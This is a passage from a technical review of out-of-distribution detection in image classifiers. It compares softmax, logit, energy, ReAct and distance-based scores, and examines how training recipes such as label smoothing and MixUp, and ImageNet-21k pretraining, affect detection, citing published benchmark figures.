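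The formula also shows why simple two-dimensional plots make MSP look worse than it is. The obvious outliers in these plots are scaled-up copies of training points, which have longer features. Scaling up a photograph in this way only makes its pixels too bright, which a simple check on pixel values would catch.

Pearce and colleagues next measured where softmax scores fail. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. Their softmax score was the entropy of the probabilities, which did slightly better than MSP. They compared it with a density score, which models the distribution of training features and flags inputs in sparse regions. They attributed the density score's advantage to extrapolation, in which OOD inputs land away from the training features but in regions where the network is confident. They attributed the rest of the shortfall from 100%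 to feature overlap, in which OOD inputs land among the training features.

| Training set | AUROC of softmax entropy | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

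Feature overlap causes larger losses than extrapolation on average, but smaller ones on the two simplest datasets. The extrapolation column also includes losses from ambiguous ID images, which rightly receive low confidence. The overlap column includes only what the density model failed to detect, so a better model of the same features might shrink it. Even so, on CIFAR-100 the choice between the two scores matters much less than the features.

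### Missing features and richer features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that logit-based detectors work mainly because a new object lacks familiar features, and that the detectors do not respond to what is new about it. The cat logit, for example, is a weighted sum of features that cats usually show. An unfamiliar animal activates fewer of them, so the sum is smaller. The network has no feature for a trait that wasn't useful in training, so the trait itself does not help the detector flag the animal.

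In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes raised about ten features above an activation of 1, and images of the other four classes raised about six. To see whether the missing features belonged to the objects or the backgrounds, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight classes of everyday photographs, including dogs and trains. They blurred the objects to find which features responded to them, then showed the network images from seven new classes. The lowest maximum logit among the new-class images was about 7.5 below the usual value for the predicted class. Features that normally respond to the object and raise that class's logit accounted for 6.2 of this drop. Across all 857 new-class images, the same group of features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

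The signal they explained was weak, with an AUROC of 67%. Some new objects activated the familiar features more strongly than the average known object does, so a detector that relies on those features being missing cannot detect them.

The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something hides a familiar object. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%. They expect a new object to go undetected if a familiar one is beside it, because the familiar object supplies all the expected features. Where that is likely, they recommend locating each object first and scoring it separately.

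What the hypothesis predicts for a network with richer features depends on which features it gains. On average, the logit of class k differs between its own objects and new objects by

Σⱼ wₖⱼ (average hⱼ on known objects − average hⱼ on new objects)

A feature with positive weight widens this difference only if known objects activate it more than new ones do.

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier adds 2 to the cat logit for each cat feature it finds, and the dog logit stays at 0. A cat has pointed ears and a short muzzle, so its logit is 4 and its MSP is 0.982. A fox has only the ears, so it gets 2 and 0.881. A richer network might learn one more feature, with any of these results:

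- If foxes lack the feature, the cat rises to 6 and the fox stays at 2, so detection becomes easier.
- If foxes share it, as they do slit pupils, the cat rises to 6 and the fox to 4. The fox now gets the confidence that cats used to get, and an old threshold may accept it, but foxes still score below cats.
- If foxes share it and it is visible in only half the photographs of each animal, cats score 4 or 6 and foxes score 2 or 4. AUROC falls from 100% to 87.5%, counting ties as half.

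Training for accuracy rewards features that separate cats from dogs, whether or not foxes share them, so it doesn't favour the first outcome over the other two.

In Dietterich and Guyer's own test, the network trained on more classes was better at detecting new ones. They took ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten others as new, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on those plus the remaining 80. Using the maximum logit over the ten known classes, the first network reached an AUROC of 75.7% and the second 88.6%. Many of the second network's features were more specialised, as the hypothesis would suggest, but it had also seen far more images. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes the opposite danger, a "familiarity trap" in which a network confuses new classes with very similar training classes at high confidence. Seleznova and colleagues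 suspect that something like this happens with pretrained features, which may be general enough to suppress the irregularities that behaviour-based scores rely on.

### Other behaviour-based scores

Four widely used alternatives to MSP change what counts as abnormal. In each, a higher score means a more familiar input.

| Score | Formula | Behaviour it expects from OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | max zₖ | Weak evidence for every known class |
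| Energy | log Σ exp(zₖ) | Weak evidence in total |
| ODIN | MSP of the logits z(x̃)/T, for a slightly altered input x̃ | A confidence that small changes to the input barely raise |
| ReAct | Any of these scores, computed from the logits W min(h, c) + b | A few unusually large activations |

The maximum logit beat MSP in all five of Dietterich and Guyer's comparisons, by between 0.5 and 3.3 points of AUROC. Another of their findings suggests that this advantage does not come from the logits' common level, which softmax discards. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change the training loss, so training should do little to move their common level. In their network, the weights on each feature summed to almost zero across the classes.

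The average logit therefore hardly varies between inputs in such a network, and a pair like (10, 8, 8) and (4, 2, 2) would rarely occur. The maximum logit then ranks inputs by their average gap, as MSP does at a very high temperature. The maximum logit's advantage over ordinary MSP must come from how it combines the gaps. In Seleznova and colleagues' tests on two CIFAR-100 networks, the average AUROCs of the maximum logit and ODIN agreed to within about 0.01 points, which fits this reasoning.

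The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it for OOD detection in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. The score is the negative of the energy, so familiar inputs have low energy. To illustrate the score's value, the paper compares a CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number. Their MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, and their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Both measures rank the photograph first, so this pair alone gives no reason to prefer either, despite the larger gap in energy scores. Across six OOD datasets, replacing MSP with the energy score reduced average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets.

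Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs. The training loss does not guarantee this, because a network could shift all of an input's logits by a constant that differs from input to input. This would change the energies arbitrarily without changing any softmax probability. The link to density is therefore an extra assumption, and the support for energy comes from its empirical results.

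ODIN divides the logits by the temperature T and moves each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log MSP_T(x))

Here MSP_T is the softmax confidence at temperature T, and the gradient ∇ₓ gives its sensitivity to each pixel. For small ε, the log-confidence rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The alteration helps if ID images have larger gradients than OOD images. Liang and colleagues observed this in their networks, but Dietterich and Guyer did not see the effect in theirs. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) later removed the need to tune ε on OOD images.

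ReAct caps every feature at a level c before computing the logits. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) introduced it after observing that OOD images produced sharp peaks in some features of an ImageNet ResNet-50, while the average activation on ID images was nearly the same across features. They set c so that 90% of ID activations fell below it. On ImageNet, capping the features lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%, but on CIFAR-10 the gain was under three points.

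These peaks seem to conflict with the familiarity hypothesis, since Dietterich and Guyer found fewer strong activations on new classes at almost every level they checked. Both findings can be true of different networks and datasets, and an image can also lack most familiar features while strongly activating a few. But where the peaks are absent, capping activations may remove more from ID inputs than from OOD inputs. On one of Seleznova and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks, ReAct had an average AUROC of 21%, far worse than chance, while energy alone had 84%. A badly chosen cap could also contribute to such a low score. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, ReAct's AUROC fell from 93% to 58% when they set the cap at the 10th percentile.

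### Where the two families meet

Seleznova and colleagues classify ODIN, energy and ReAct as behaviour-based scores, and the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and their own GradPCA as geometric scores. GradPCA searches for structure in the network's gradients.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) divides scores differently, into those computed from features and those computed from outputs. The two divisions mostly agree, but ReAct doesn't fit neatly into either. It caps features at a limit based on the range of in-distribution activations, then scores the outputs. GradPCA measures a geometric regularity, but in the gradients of the network's outputs.

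The maximum logit is also more geometric than its usual label suggests. Pearce and colleagues found that the features of each class tend to line up with that class's weights. If the weights wₖ equal the class mean exactly, the squared distance from an input's features to that mean is

‖h − wₖ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2wₖ·h + ‖wₖ‖²

The middle term contains the logit, so a high logit and a short distance often go together. But when the features are too long, the logit and the distance can both be large. Let wₖ have length 1. Features equal to wₖ have a logit of 1 and a distance of 0. Features equal to 3wₖ have a logit of 3, which makes the input look more familiar, and a distance of 2, which makes it look less familiar. A detector based on distance can therefore flag an input for having too much of a familiar feature, while one based on the maximum logit flags only inputs that have too little.

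## How training recipes that raise accuracy affect detection

For several years, the evidence favoured training a more accurate classifier as a way to catch more unfamiliar inputs. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers with higher accuracy on their own classes were also better at detecting new classes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, found the same tendency across 525 networks.

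Vaze and colleagues began with a small convolutional network, trained on some classes of digits, house numbers or small photographs and tested on others. They compared softmax confidence (MSP) with two versions of a specialised open-set method. Across all the datasets and methods, the linear correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. Differences between the datasets account for some of this correlation, because digits are easier than photographs both to classify and to separate from new classes.

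A second experiment, on TinyImageNet alone, avoided that problem by keeping the same network architecture and improving its training step by step, with more epochs, a better learning-rate schedule, stronger augmentation and finally an ensemble of five networks. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 85.3%, and the AUROC of the maximum logit rose from 69.6% to 84.0%. Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of only 57.7% for the MSP baseline on this test, using networks trained for 30 epochs. Much of the apparent advantage of specialised methods came from comparing them with an undertrained classifier.

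Vaze and colleagues compared different architectures on ImageNet. The correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.88 for new classes close in meaning to the training classes and 0.63 for distant ones. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in depth, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Galil and colleagues compared networks that differed in most respects, including architecture, size and training method, and mainly used MSP as the score. They built a separate test for each network by measuring its average confidence on each of thousands of new classes, sorting the classes by that average and picking out groups of 1,000 at eleven levels of difficulty. Accuracy and detection performance were positively correlated, although every network was close to chance at the hardest level.

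Vaze and colleagues offered two explanations for the link between accuracy and detection. One relies on calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct, so a network that generalises better should have more reliable confidence. Its confidence should therefore be low on new classes. This last step is weak because calibration concerns only ID inputs.

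The other explanation is that the feature vectors of known classes grew much longer during training than those of new classes, which moved the logits of the two groups apart. This growth depends on training labels that reward ever larger logits, and many modern recipes change those labels.

### One architecture and 56 recipes

Comparing different architectures cannot isolate the effect of training, because larger networks may be better at both classification and detection. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 56 networks that share an architecture and training data and differ only in the training recipe. One is the standard network, 15 use adversarial training (on images altered to provoke errors), 22 use various augmentations, 7 use contrastive or self-supervised learning, 10 use improved general-purpose recipes, and 1 has frozen random filters. Krumpl and colleagues tested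 the 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, ranging from close relatives of the ImageNet classes to digits and synthetic patterns.

AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38) and fell slightly at higher accuracies (−0.082). Over the whole range, the correlation was 0.04. The same pattern appeared in all four categories of OOD data and with FPR95.

The correlation between accuracy and detection is very weak, at −0.082. A correlation of −1 would mean that every gain in accuracy came with worse detection. The correlation is statistically significant only because the calculation uses thousands of results, counting each combination of network, detector and OOD data separately.

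That way of counting also obscures the relationship with accuracy, because results vary much more between detectors and datasets than between networks. When each network's results are averaged first, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.58 between accuracy and average detection performance across the 27 networks at or above the baseline. The more accurate of these networks therefore tend to have lower averages, but accuracy is almost useless for predicting how one detector will perform on one dataset.

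Even average AUROCs vary widely among networks with similar accuracy. Networks trained with A2 and A1h, two recipes from the model library timm, have accuracies of 79.9% and 80.2% but average AUROCs of 86.7% and 75.7%. A network trained only on ImageNet pictures redrawn in other styles has an accuracy of 60.2% and an average AUROC of 84.7%. A network trained with a third timm recipe, A1, has the same average AUROC, but its accuracy is 20 points higher.

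The size of the decline also depends on the detector. It was pronounced for ReAct and for SCALE, which rescales activations instead of capping them. It was negligible for GRAM and for GEN, a score based on how the predicted probability is spread over the classes. KLM, which compares the predicted probabilities with a typical pattern for each class, showed no decline.

Krumpl and colleagues describe MSP's rise below the baseline as steep, but they give no number for its slope above the baseline. They also do not list MSP among the detectors that fell sharply or among those that barely fell. The correlation of −0.082 is therefore not a measurement of MSP. GEN and KLM, which also use only softmax probabilities, stayed stable, which is a reason to doubt that better training harms every confidence score.

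### Why a benchmark on one network can mislead

Krumpl and colleagues then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. The category of OOD data accounted for the largest share, 34.22%, followed by the interaction between network and detector at 21.05%. This interaction is the extent to which a detector does better or worse on a particular network than the general quality of each would predict. The network alone accounted for 9.69% and the detector alone for 7.08%.

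A benchmark with a single network cannot separate a detector's general quality from its fit to that network. Together, the two account for 28.13% of the variation in these data, and fit accounts for three quarters of that share. So when one detector beats another on a single network, most of the difference may disappear or reverse on another network. Near-OOD data partly hide this effect because all the detectors perform poorly on them. When Krumpl and colleagues left those data out, the share due to fit grew to about a third of the variation.

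SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, despite its pronounced decline. GRAM was second with 6.54, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. MSP ranked among the lower detectors. SCALE, ReAct and ASH, a detector that prunes activations, performed at or near their best on the standard network, which researchers usually use to develop and compare detectors. GRAM lost only 1.7 points of AUROC on average when moved from the standard network to the others.

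Someone with an ordinary ResNet-50 can reasonably follow the published rankings. Someone with a heavily customised network should not expect them to hold.

### What softened labels do to the logits

Label smoothing, MixUp and CutMix all raise accuracy partly by making the training targets less certain. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing moves a fraction β of the probability from the correct class and shares it equally among all K classes:

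target for the correct class = 1 − β + β/K

target for each other class = β/K

With ten classes and the typical β of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss changes with each logit at the rate

∂loss/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ the target. Training lowers a logit when this rate is positive and raises it when it is negative. Suppose the network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. Under ordinary labels the rate is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so training pushes the logit up further. Under smoothed labels it is 0.95 − 0.91 = +0.04, so training pushes the logit down.

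The smoothed loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the targets, which happens when the correct logit leads each rival by

log(0.91 / 0.01) ≈ 4.5

Under ordinary labels there is no such limit, because a wider gap always lowers the loss a little. For example, ordinary training might give a familiar photograph a gap of 8 and an unfamiliar one a gap of 4, so their MSPs are 0.997 and 0.858. If smoothing lowers the familiar photograph's gap to 4.5 and leaves the other at 4, their MSPs are about 0.91 and 0.858. The order is still correct, but the difference between the gaps has shrunk from 4 to 0.5, and ordinary variation among photographs will now reverse the order in many such pairs.

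MixUp blends two training images and mixes their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, and the loss is lowest when the two logits differ by only log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. CutMix usually divides the label according to the area each image covers. Both methods make very large logits less useful for lowering the training loss.

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) found that smaller logits make detection worse when the logits of ID images shrink by a larger fraction than those of OOD images. Suppose the maximum logit is 12 for an ID image and 9 for an OOD image. If both shrink by a quarter, to 9 and 6.75, the ID image still has the larger logit. If the first shrinks by 40% and the second by 10%, they become 7.2 and 8.1, and the OOD image now has the larger logit.

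Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and MixUp reduced the maximum logit more for ID images than for OOD images on ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. A likely reason is that ordinary training enlarges the logits of familiar images the most, so a limit on large logits affects those images first.

The closer a MixUp blend of two images was to half and half, the more its maximum logit resembled that of an OOD image. After training with MixUp, the network separated plain images from blends less well than before, and Xiong and colleagues argue that this brings plain images closer to OOD images too.

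### Shorter features and narrower logits

Krumpl and colleagues examined four of their networks more closely. One used the second-generation training recipe from the model library torchvision, which combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing and other changes. The last two columns use iNaturalist photographs as OOD data and follow OpenOOD's definition of FPR95, which counts false alarms on ID images.

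| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC of 21 detectors | Mean feature length, baseline = 100 | FPR95 of maximum logit | FPR95 of ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 89.1% | 100 | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% | 76 | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% | 48 | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| Torchvision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 34 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, accuracy rises, the feature vectors get shorter, and the maximum logits of ID and OOD images overlap more. ReAct starts out much better than the maximum logit at detecting OOD images but ends up worse, as the activation peaks it relies on get smaller along with the features.

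Krumpl and colleagues describe the features as increasingly compressed. The features did become shorter, with far more entries near zero, and their total variance in the torchvision 2 network is less than a quarter of the baseline's. However, a measure of how many directions the features effectively use fell slightly with MixUp and CutMix but doubled in the torchvision 2 network, so they did not collapse into fewer dimensions there.

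These results also count against the calibration argument. The torchvision 2 network has an average gap of 41 points between confidence and accuracy. Since it is right 81% of the time, overconfidence can account for at most 19 of those points, so most of the gap must be underconfidence. Good calibration does not guarantee good detection. The network trained with timm's D recipe is slightly better calibrated than the standard network, but its average AUROC is 5.6 points lower. Across all the networks, the correlation between calibration error and AUROC is only −0.17, and adversarial training accounts for nearly all of it.

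### Which parts of the recipe do the damage

The torchvision 2 recipe changes many things. Xiong and colleagues separated their effects by training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet200 several times, adding one change to the older recipe each time. Random erasing, which blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment, which applies a random distortion such as a change in brightness, had little effect on the maximum logit's AUROC. Longer training, a different weight decay and averaging the weights over time also made little difference. Label smoothing and MixUp each lowered the AUROC substantially. MixUp lowered it from 87.0% to 84.0% while raising accuracy by half a point.

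With a nearest-neighbour score, each of these changes moved AUROC by a point or less. The harm therefore comes from a few components and mainly affects scores that use logits.

The augmentation results in Krumpl and colleagues' study fit this account. AugMix combines several distorted copies of the same image and leaves its label unchanged. The AugMix network has almost the same accuracy as the MixUp network, 77.6%, but its average AUROC is 89.7%, slightly above the baseline.

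RegMixup adds the MixUp loss to the ordinary loss, so the network still trains on unblended images with full labels. Its average AUROC was less than a point below the baseline in Krumpl and colleagues' study, and its maximum-logit AUROC matched the older recipe's almost exactly in Xiong and colleagues' test. Blending images does little harm to detection if the network also trains on unblended images with full labels.

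### Retraining the last layer

If softened labels mainly distort the logits, replacing the layer that computes them should help. Xiong and colleagues do this with AugDelete, which keeps the trained encoder fixed, computes the features of the training images once and retrains only the final linear layer, without label smoothing or MixUp. The table gives AUROC for torchvision's ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD data. The NNGuide score combines energy with similarity to the nearest training features.

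| | Older recipe | Torchvision 2 | Torchvision 2 with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| ASH | 84.0% | 53.5% | 81.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| NNGuide | 86.7% | 65.8% | 77.5% |
| Classification accuracy | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.3% |

The repair restores all the AUROC that the maximum logit had lost and lowers the network's accuracy by only 0.6 points. A tenth of the training images is enough for most of the benefit, and the gains level off at 20% to 30%.

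AugDelete restores less of the lost detection performance at a strict threshold. The maximum logit's FPR95 was 53.0% under the older recipe, 84.8% under torchvision 2 and 63.1% after AugDelete. A team that needs to catch nearly all OOD images would still have more false alarms than with the older network.

These results indicate that most, but not all, of the damage is in the final layer. The nearest-neighbour score, which does not use the final layer, lost only 0.7 points under the new recipe. That score also did not change under AugDelete, but this is not further evidence, because AugDelete leaves the features alone. NNGuide stays nine points below its old level even with a new final layer, so the features have also worsened in some way. In the smaller ImageNet200 network, AugDelete recovered about two thirds of the points that the maximum logit score had lost.

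This is consistent with features being only a third as long as before, because a linear layer can compensate for uniformly short features by using larger weights. The layer cannot restore differences between familiar and unfamiliar images that the encoder no longer represents, which probably explains the remaining losses.

To repair the features as well, Xiong and colleagues trained networks from scratch with AugRevise, which keeps the harmless distortions and drops label smoothing. It also adds a loss that pushes the energy score of an unblended image above that of a blended one, with a target gap of log 2 (about 0.69) for an even blend. AugDelete then retrains the final layer. On ImageNet, the resulting network had an accuracy of 77.7% and an AUROC of 84.8% with either MSP or the maximum logit. The older recipe had an accuracy of 76.2% and an AUROC of 83.0% with the maximum logit. Accuracy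 and detection can therefore improve together, although this network is still three points less accurate than torchvision 2.

### Other explanations

Softened labels can also improve detection. When Vaze and colleagues added label smoothing to their TinyImageNet network, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.2%, and the maximum logit's AUROC rose from 78.4% to 83.0%. The setting is far from ImageNet, since the network had only 20 classes and the smoothing value was 0.9 instead of the usual 0.1. Still, the result is a direct exception to Xiong and colleagues' finding that softened labels make the maximum logit worse at detection.

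Knowledge distillation is another exception. It trains a network to reproduce another network's output probabilities, which are also less certain than ordinary labels. Galil and colleagues found that it consistently improved detection of new classes. This may be because these probabilities differ from image to image and indicate which classes an image resembles, whereas label smoothing treats all the wrong classes alike.

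Detection can also decline without softened labels. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, a network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of each class together, had an accuracy of 77.4% and an average AUROC of 79.0%, ten points below the baseline.

Adversarial training could also explain why detection rises with accuracy in the low-accuracy range. All 15 adversarially trained networks are less accurate than the baseline, and they make up about half of the networks in that range. Stronger adversarial training lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits, so it could weaken detection directly. When Krumpl and colleagues calculated the correlation within each family of recipes, it was 0.38 for adversarial training and not significant for augmentations, self-supervised learning or improved recipes. The overall curve of detection against accuracy may therefore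 combine several groups of networks with different problems.

Restricting the study to ResNet-50 makes the comparison of recipes cleaner but provides limited evidence about other architectures. Krumpl and colleagues also tried four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. These were more accurate than most of the ResNets but no better at detection, and distance scores again held up better than activation-shaping ones. Four transformers are too few to establish a trend. However, Xiong and colleagues saw detection worsen from the older torchvision recipe to the newer one in several other architectures, so the harm is evidently not limited to ResNet-50.

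The older positive findings may still hold for the models compared. Using a deeper ResNet and training the same ResNet with label smoothing both raise accuracy, but they change the logits differently. Some of the transformers in these comparisons were also trained on more data, which has its own effects.

A team choosing between two pretrained networks should find out how each was trained before comparing their accuracies. If the more accurate one used label smoothing, MixUp or CutMix, the team can retrain the final layer or switch to a distance score, but should measure detection again either way.

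## How pretraining changes which detector works

The ResNets that Krumpl and colleagues studied were trained only on ImageNet, the dataset they classify. Many teams instead fine-tune a pretrained network, continuing its training on their own task. The claim that better features harm confidence-based detection and help geometric scores comes mainly from Seleznova and colleagues, who compared pretrained networks with networks trained only on the task.

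### Three pairs of networks

On the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, Seleznova and colleagues compared a pretrained network with one trained on that dataset alone. They describe the two networks in each pair as similar in architecture and accuracy. The pretrained networks are ResNets that Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Big Transfer (BiT)*. They were trained first on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 classes, and then on one of the three datasets.

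The OOD images for ImageNet came from two scene collections (Places and SUN), iNaturalist and Textures. For the CIFAR networks, they were house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes. The table gives the average AUROC on the task-only network, then on the pretrained one.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.5% → 61.7% | 82.1% → 82.1% | 90.6% → 86.2% |
| Energy | 83.9% → 67.6% | 84.3% → 85.5% | 90.9% → 78.0% |
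| GAIA-A | 87.9% → 47.4% | 85.8% → 81.3% | 96.2% → 94.0% |
| DICE | 91.7% → 70.6% | 82.8% → 93.2% | 88.7% → 34.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6% → 74.7% | 83.7% → 90.7% | 90.4% → 98.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.3% → 73.0% | 83.9% → 92.2% | 94.1% → 99.0% |
| Revisited PCA | 87.4% → 74.9% | 85.6% → 92.6% | 92.6% → 91.0% |

The first four scores are behaviour-based. GAIA-A is based on disruptions in maps of how strongly each part of the image influences the output, and DICE drops the smallest weights in the final layer before scoring the logits. The last three are geometric. Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours are distance scores, and Revisited PCA measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features.

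GAIA-A is the only behaviour-based score in the table that fell in all three pairs. MSP fell by ten points on ImageNet and four on CIFAR-10, but it did not change on CIFAR-100, where energy rose slightly. DICE rose by ten points on CIFAR-100, where it beat both distance scores on the pretrained network, but it fell far below chance on CIFAR-10. Seleznova and colleagues used a single pruning level throughout, one recommended for ImageNet, so a poor setting may explain the drop on CIFAR-10.

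Pretraining improved both distance scores in every pair, but it improved geometric scores based on a subspace only sometimes. Revisited PCA fell by 12 points on ImageNet and by nearly two on CIFAR-10. GradPCA, the paper's own gradient-based score, rose from 92.9% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 90.2% to 82.1% on ImageNet. Even after that drop, it beat every other score in the table on the pretrained ImageNet network.

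### Where the ImageNet changes come from

The ImageNet averages hide large differences between the four sets of OOD images.

| OOD images | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 67.3% → 57.1% | 30.6% → 56.8% | 51.0% → 56.3% |
| SUN | 67.9% → 56.7% | 28.5% → 57.6% | 51.8% → 57.2% |
| iNaturalist | 83.9% → 76.5% | 23.3% → 92.1% | 48.8% → 90.9% |
| Textures | 66.9% → 56.7% | 91.9% → 92.5% | 93.6% → 89.8% |

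On the task-only network, the Mahalanobis distance did far worse than chance on three of the four sets, so a large part of its gain from pretraining only makes up for that failure. On the pretrained network, all three scores had an AUROC of about 57% on scenes. The distance scores beat MSP overall only because they did much better on iNaturalist and Textures.

The largest gains are on iNaturalist. ImageNet-21k also covers many plants and animals, so the pretrained network has probably learned to tell such species apart, which would help a distance score separate them from the ImageNet classes. The new classes were therefore not entirely new to the network. A factory that wants to detect a new kind of fault in its parts would probably get less help from pretraining, because a general photograph collection is unlikely to contain anything similar.

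The test images may cause some of the decline on scenes. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) cites earlier work showing that most of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet contain a significant share of ID images. A classifier that confidently recognises an ImageNet object in a scene is right, but the test counts its confidence as a detection failure, so a more accurate network could have a lower AUROC. Seleznova and colleagues used subsets of Places, SUN and iNaturalist that other researchers had filtered to reduce the overlap. MSP also fell on every set, including Textures, so mislabelled scenes can't account for the whole decline.

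### When MSP improves on the pretrained network

On CIFAR-10, MSP's average AUROC fell from 90.6% to 86.2% with pretraining, but its FPR95 improved from 47.2% to 34.2%. Fewer OOD images passed the threshold on the pretrained network, but those that did must have ranked higher among the ID images, which lowers AUROC without affecting FPR95. Energy got worse on both measures, and its FPR95 rose from 31.0% to 49.4%.

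Seleznova and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 pair on a near-OOD task, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. MSP improved on both measures, with AUROC rising from 83.9% to 85.7% and FPR95 falling from 62.7% to 38.8%. The distance scores gained more in AUROC, with Mahalanobis rising from 85.4% to 93.6% and nearest neighbours from 89.4% to 96.0%. Switching to the pretrained network while keeping MSP would have caught more near-OOD images, though fewer than also switching to a distance score.

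### How closely the pairs match

The two networks in each pair differ in architecture as well as pretraining. On ImageNet, the pretrained network has 101 layers and the task-only one has 50. On the CIFAR datasets, the pretrained network is a ResNetV2-50 and the task-only one is a ResNet-34, a smaller network with an older design.

The networks' accuracies probably differ too. Seleznova and colleagues report 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on CIFAR-100 for their ResNet-34 networks. In the documentation for the released BiT models, Kolesnikov and colleagues list results for several networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on the full CIFAR datasets. The lowest are about 97% on CIFAR-10, two points higher than the ResNet-34, and 86.5% on CIFAR-100, more than eight points higher. The true gap depends on the checkpoint, because the release also contains CIFAR-100 networks fine-tuned on only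 1,000 images, which would be less accurate. For ImageNet, Kolesnikov and colleagues report that pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the accuracy of one very large ResNet from 81.3% to 85.4%. The pretrained network in the ImageNet pair is also deeper, which would normally widen the gap.

MSP is weakest on misclassified ID images, so a more accurate network should give it a higher AUROC. If the pretrained networks are more accurate, MSP's fall on ImageNet is harder to dismiss, and its flat result on CIFAR-100 counts slightly more against it. The distance scores' gains would also be harder to interpret, because a larger and more accurate network might have produced some of them without pretraining.

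Part of the decline in MSP and energy could also come from fine-tuning, if the pretrained networks were fine-tuned with MixUp, which trains on blended images. Kolesnikov and colleagues' standard fine-tuning rule uses MixUp on some tasks, and MixUp weakened logit-based scores in the ResNets that Xiong and colleagues tested. By contrast, the task-only network probably started from Dadalto's CIFAR-100 ResNet-34, whose model card lists ordinary cross-entropy loss with no label smoothing.

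Chance also matters, since each result comes from a single pair. Seleznova and colleagues trained another architecture, VGG16, on CIFAR-10 ten times with different random seeds. The networks had nearly identical accuracy, but GradPCA's average AUROC ranged from 86.2% to 89.8%. If MSP varies by a similar amount, its 4.4-point fall on CIFAR-10 is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the ten-point fall on ImageNet is too large to explain that way.

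Pretraining looks less decisive given the results from a third ImageNet network. Seleznova and colleagues used the same four sets of OOD images to test ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Score | Task-only ResNetV2-50 | Pretrained ResNetV2-101 | Pretrained ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.5% | 61.7% | 83.8% |
| Energy | 83.9% | 67.6% | 90.2% |
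| Mahalanobis | 43.6% | 74.7% | 88.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.3% | 73.0% | 88.4% |
| GradPCA | 90.2% | 82.1% | 91.4% |

The pretrained ResNet and the pretrained transformer both learned from ImageNet-21k, but their MSP scores differ by 22 points. MSP does better on the transformer than on the task-only ResNet, and energy beats both distance scores on the transformer. The comparison has no task-only transformer, so these figures do not isolate the effect of pretraining. They do show that ImageNet-21k pretraining does not always produce an MSP result as poor as the pretrained ResNet's.

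### Whether general features hide what is unusual

Seleznova and colleagues argue that this happens because general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that behaviour-based scores rely on. A cat-and-dog classifier could then label a fox with high confidence, but a distance score would still detect the fox because its features lie apart from those of cats and dogs.

This would explain why MSP and the distance scores moved in opposite directions on ImageNet, but it is a conjecture, because the experiments compare detection results and do not measure whether OOD images behave more normally in the pretrained networks.

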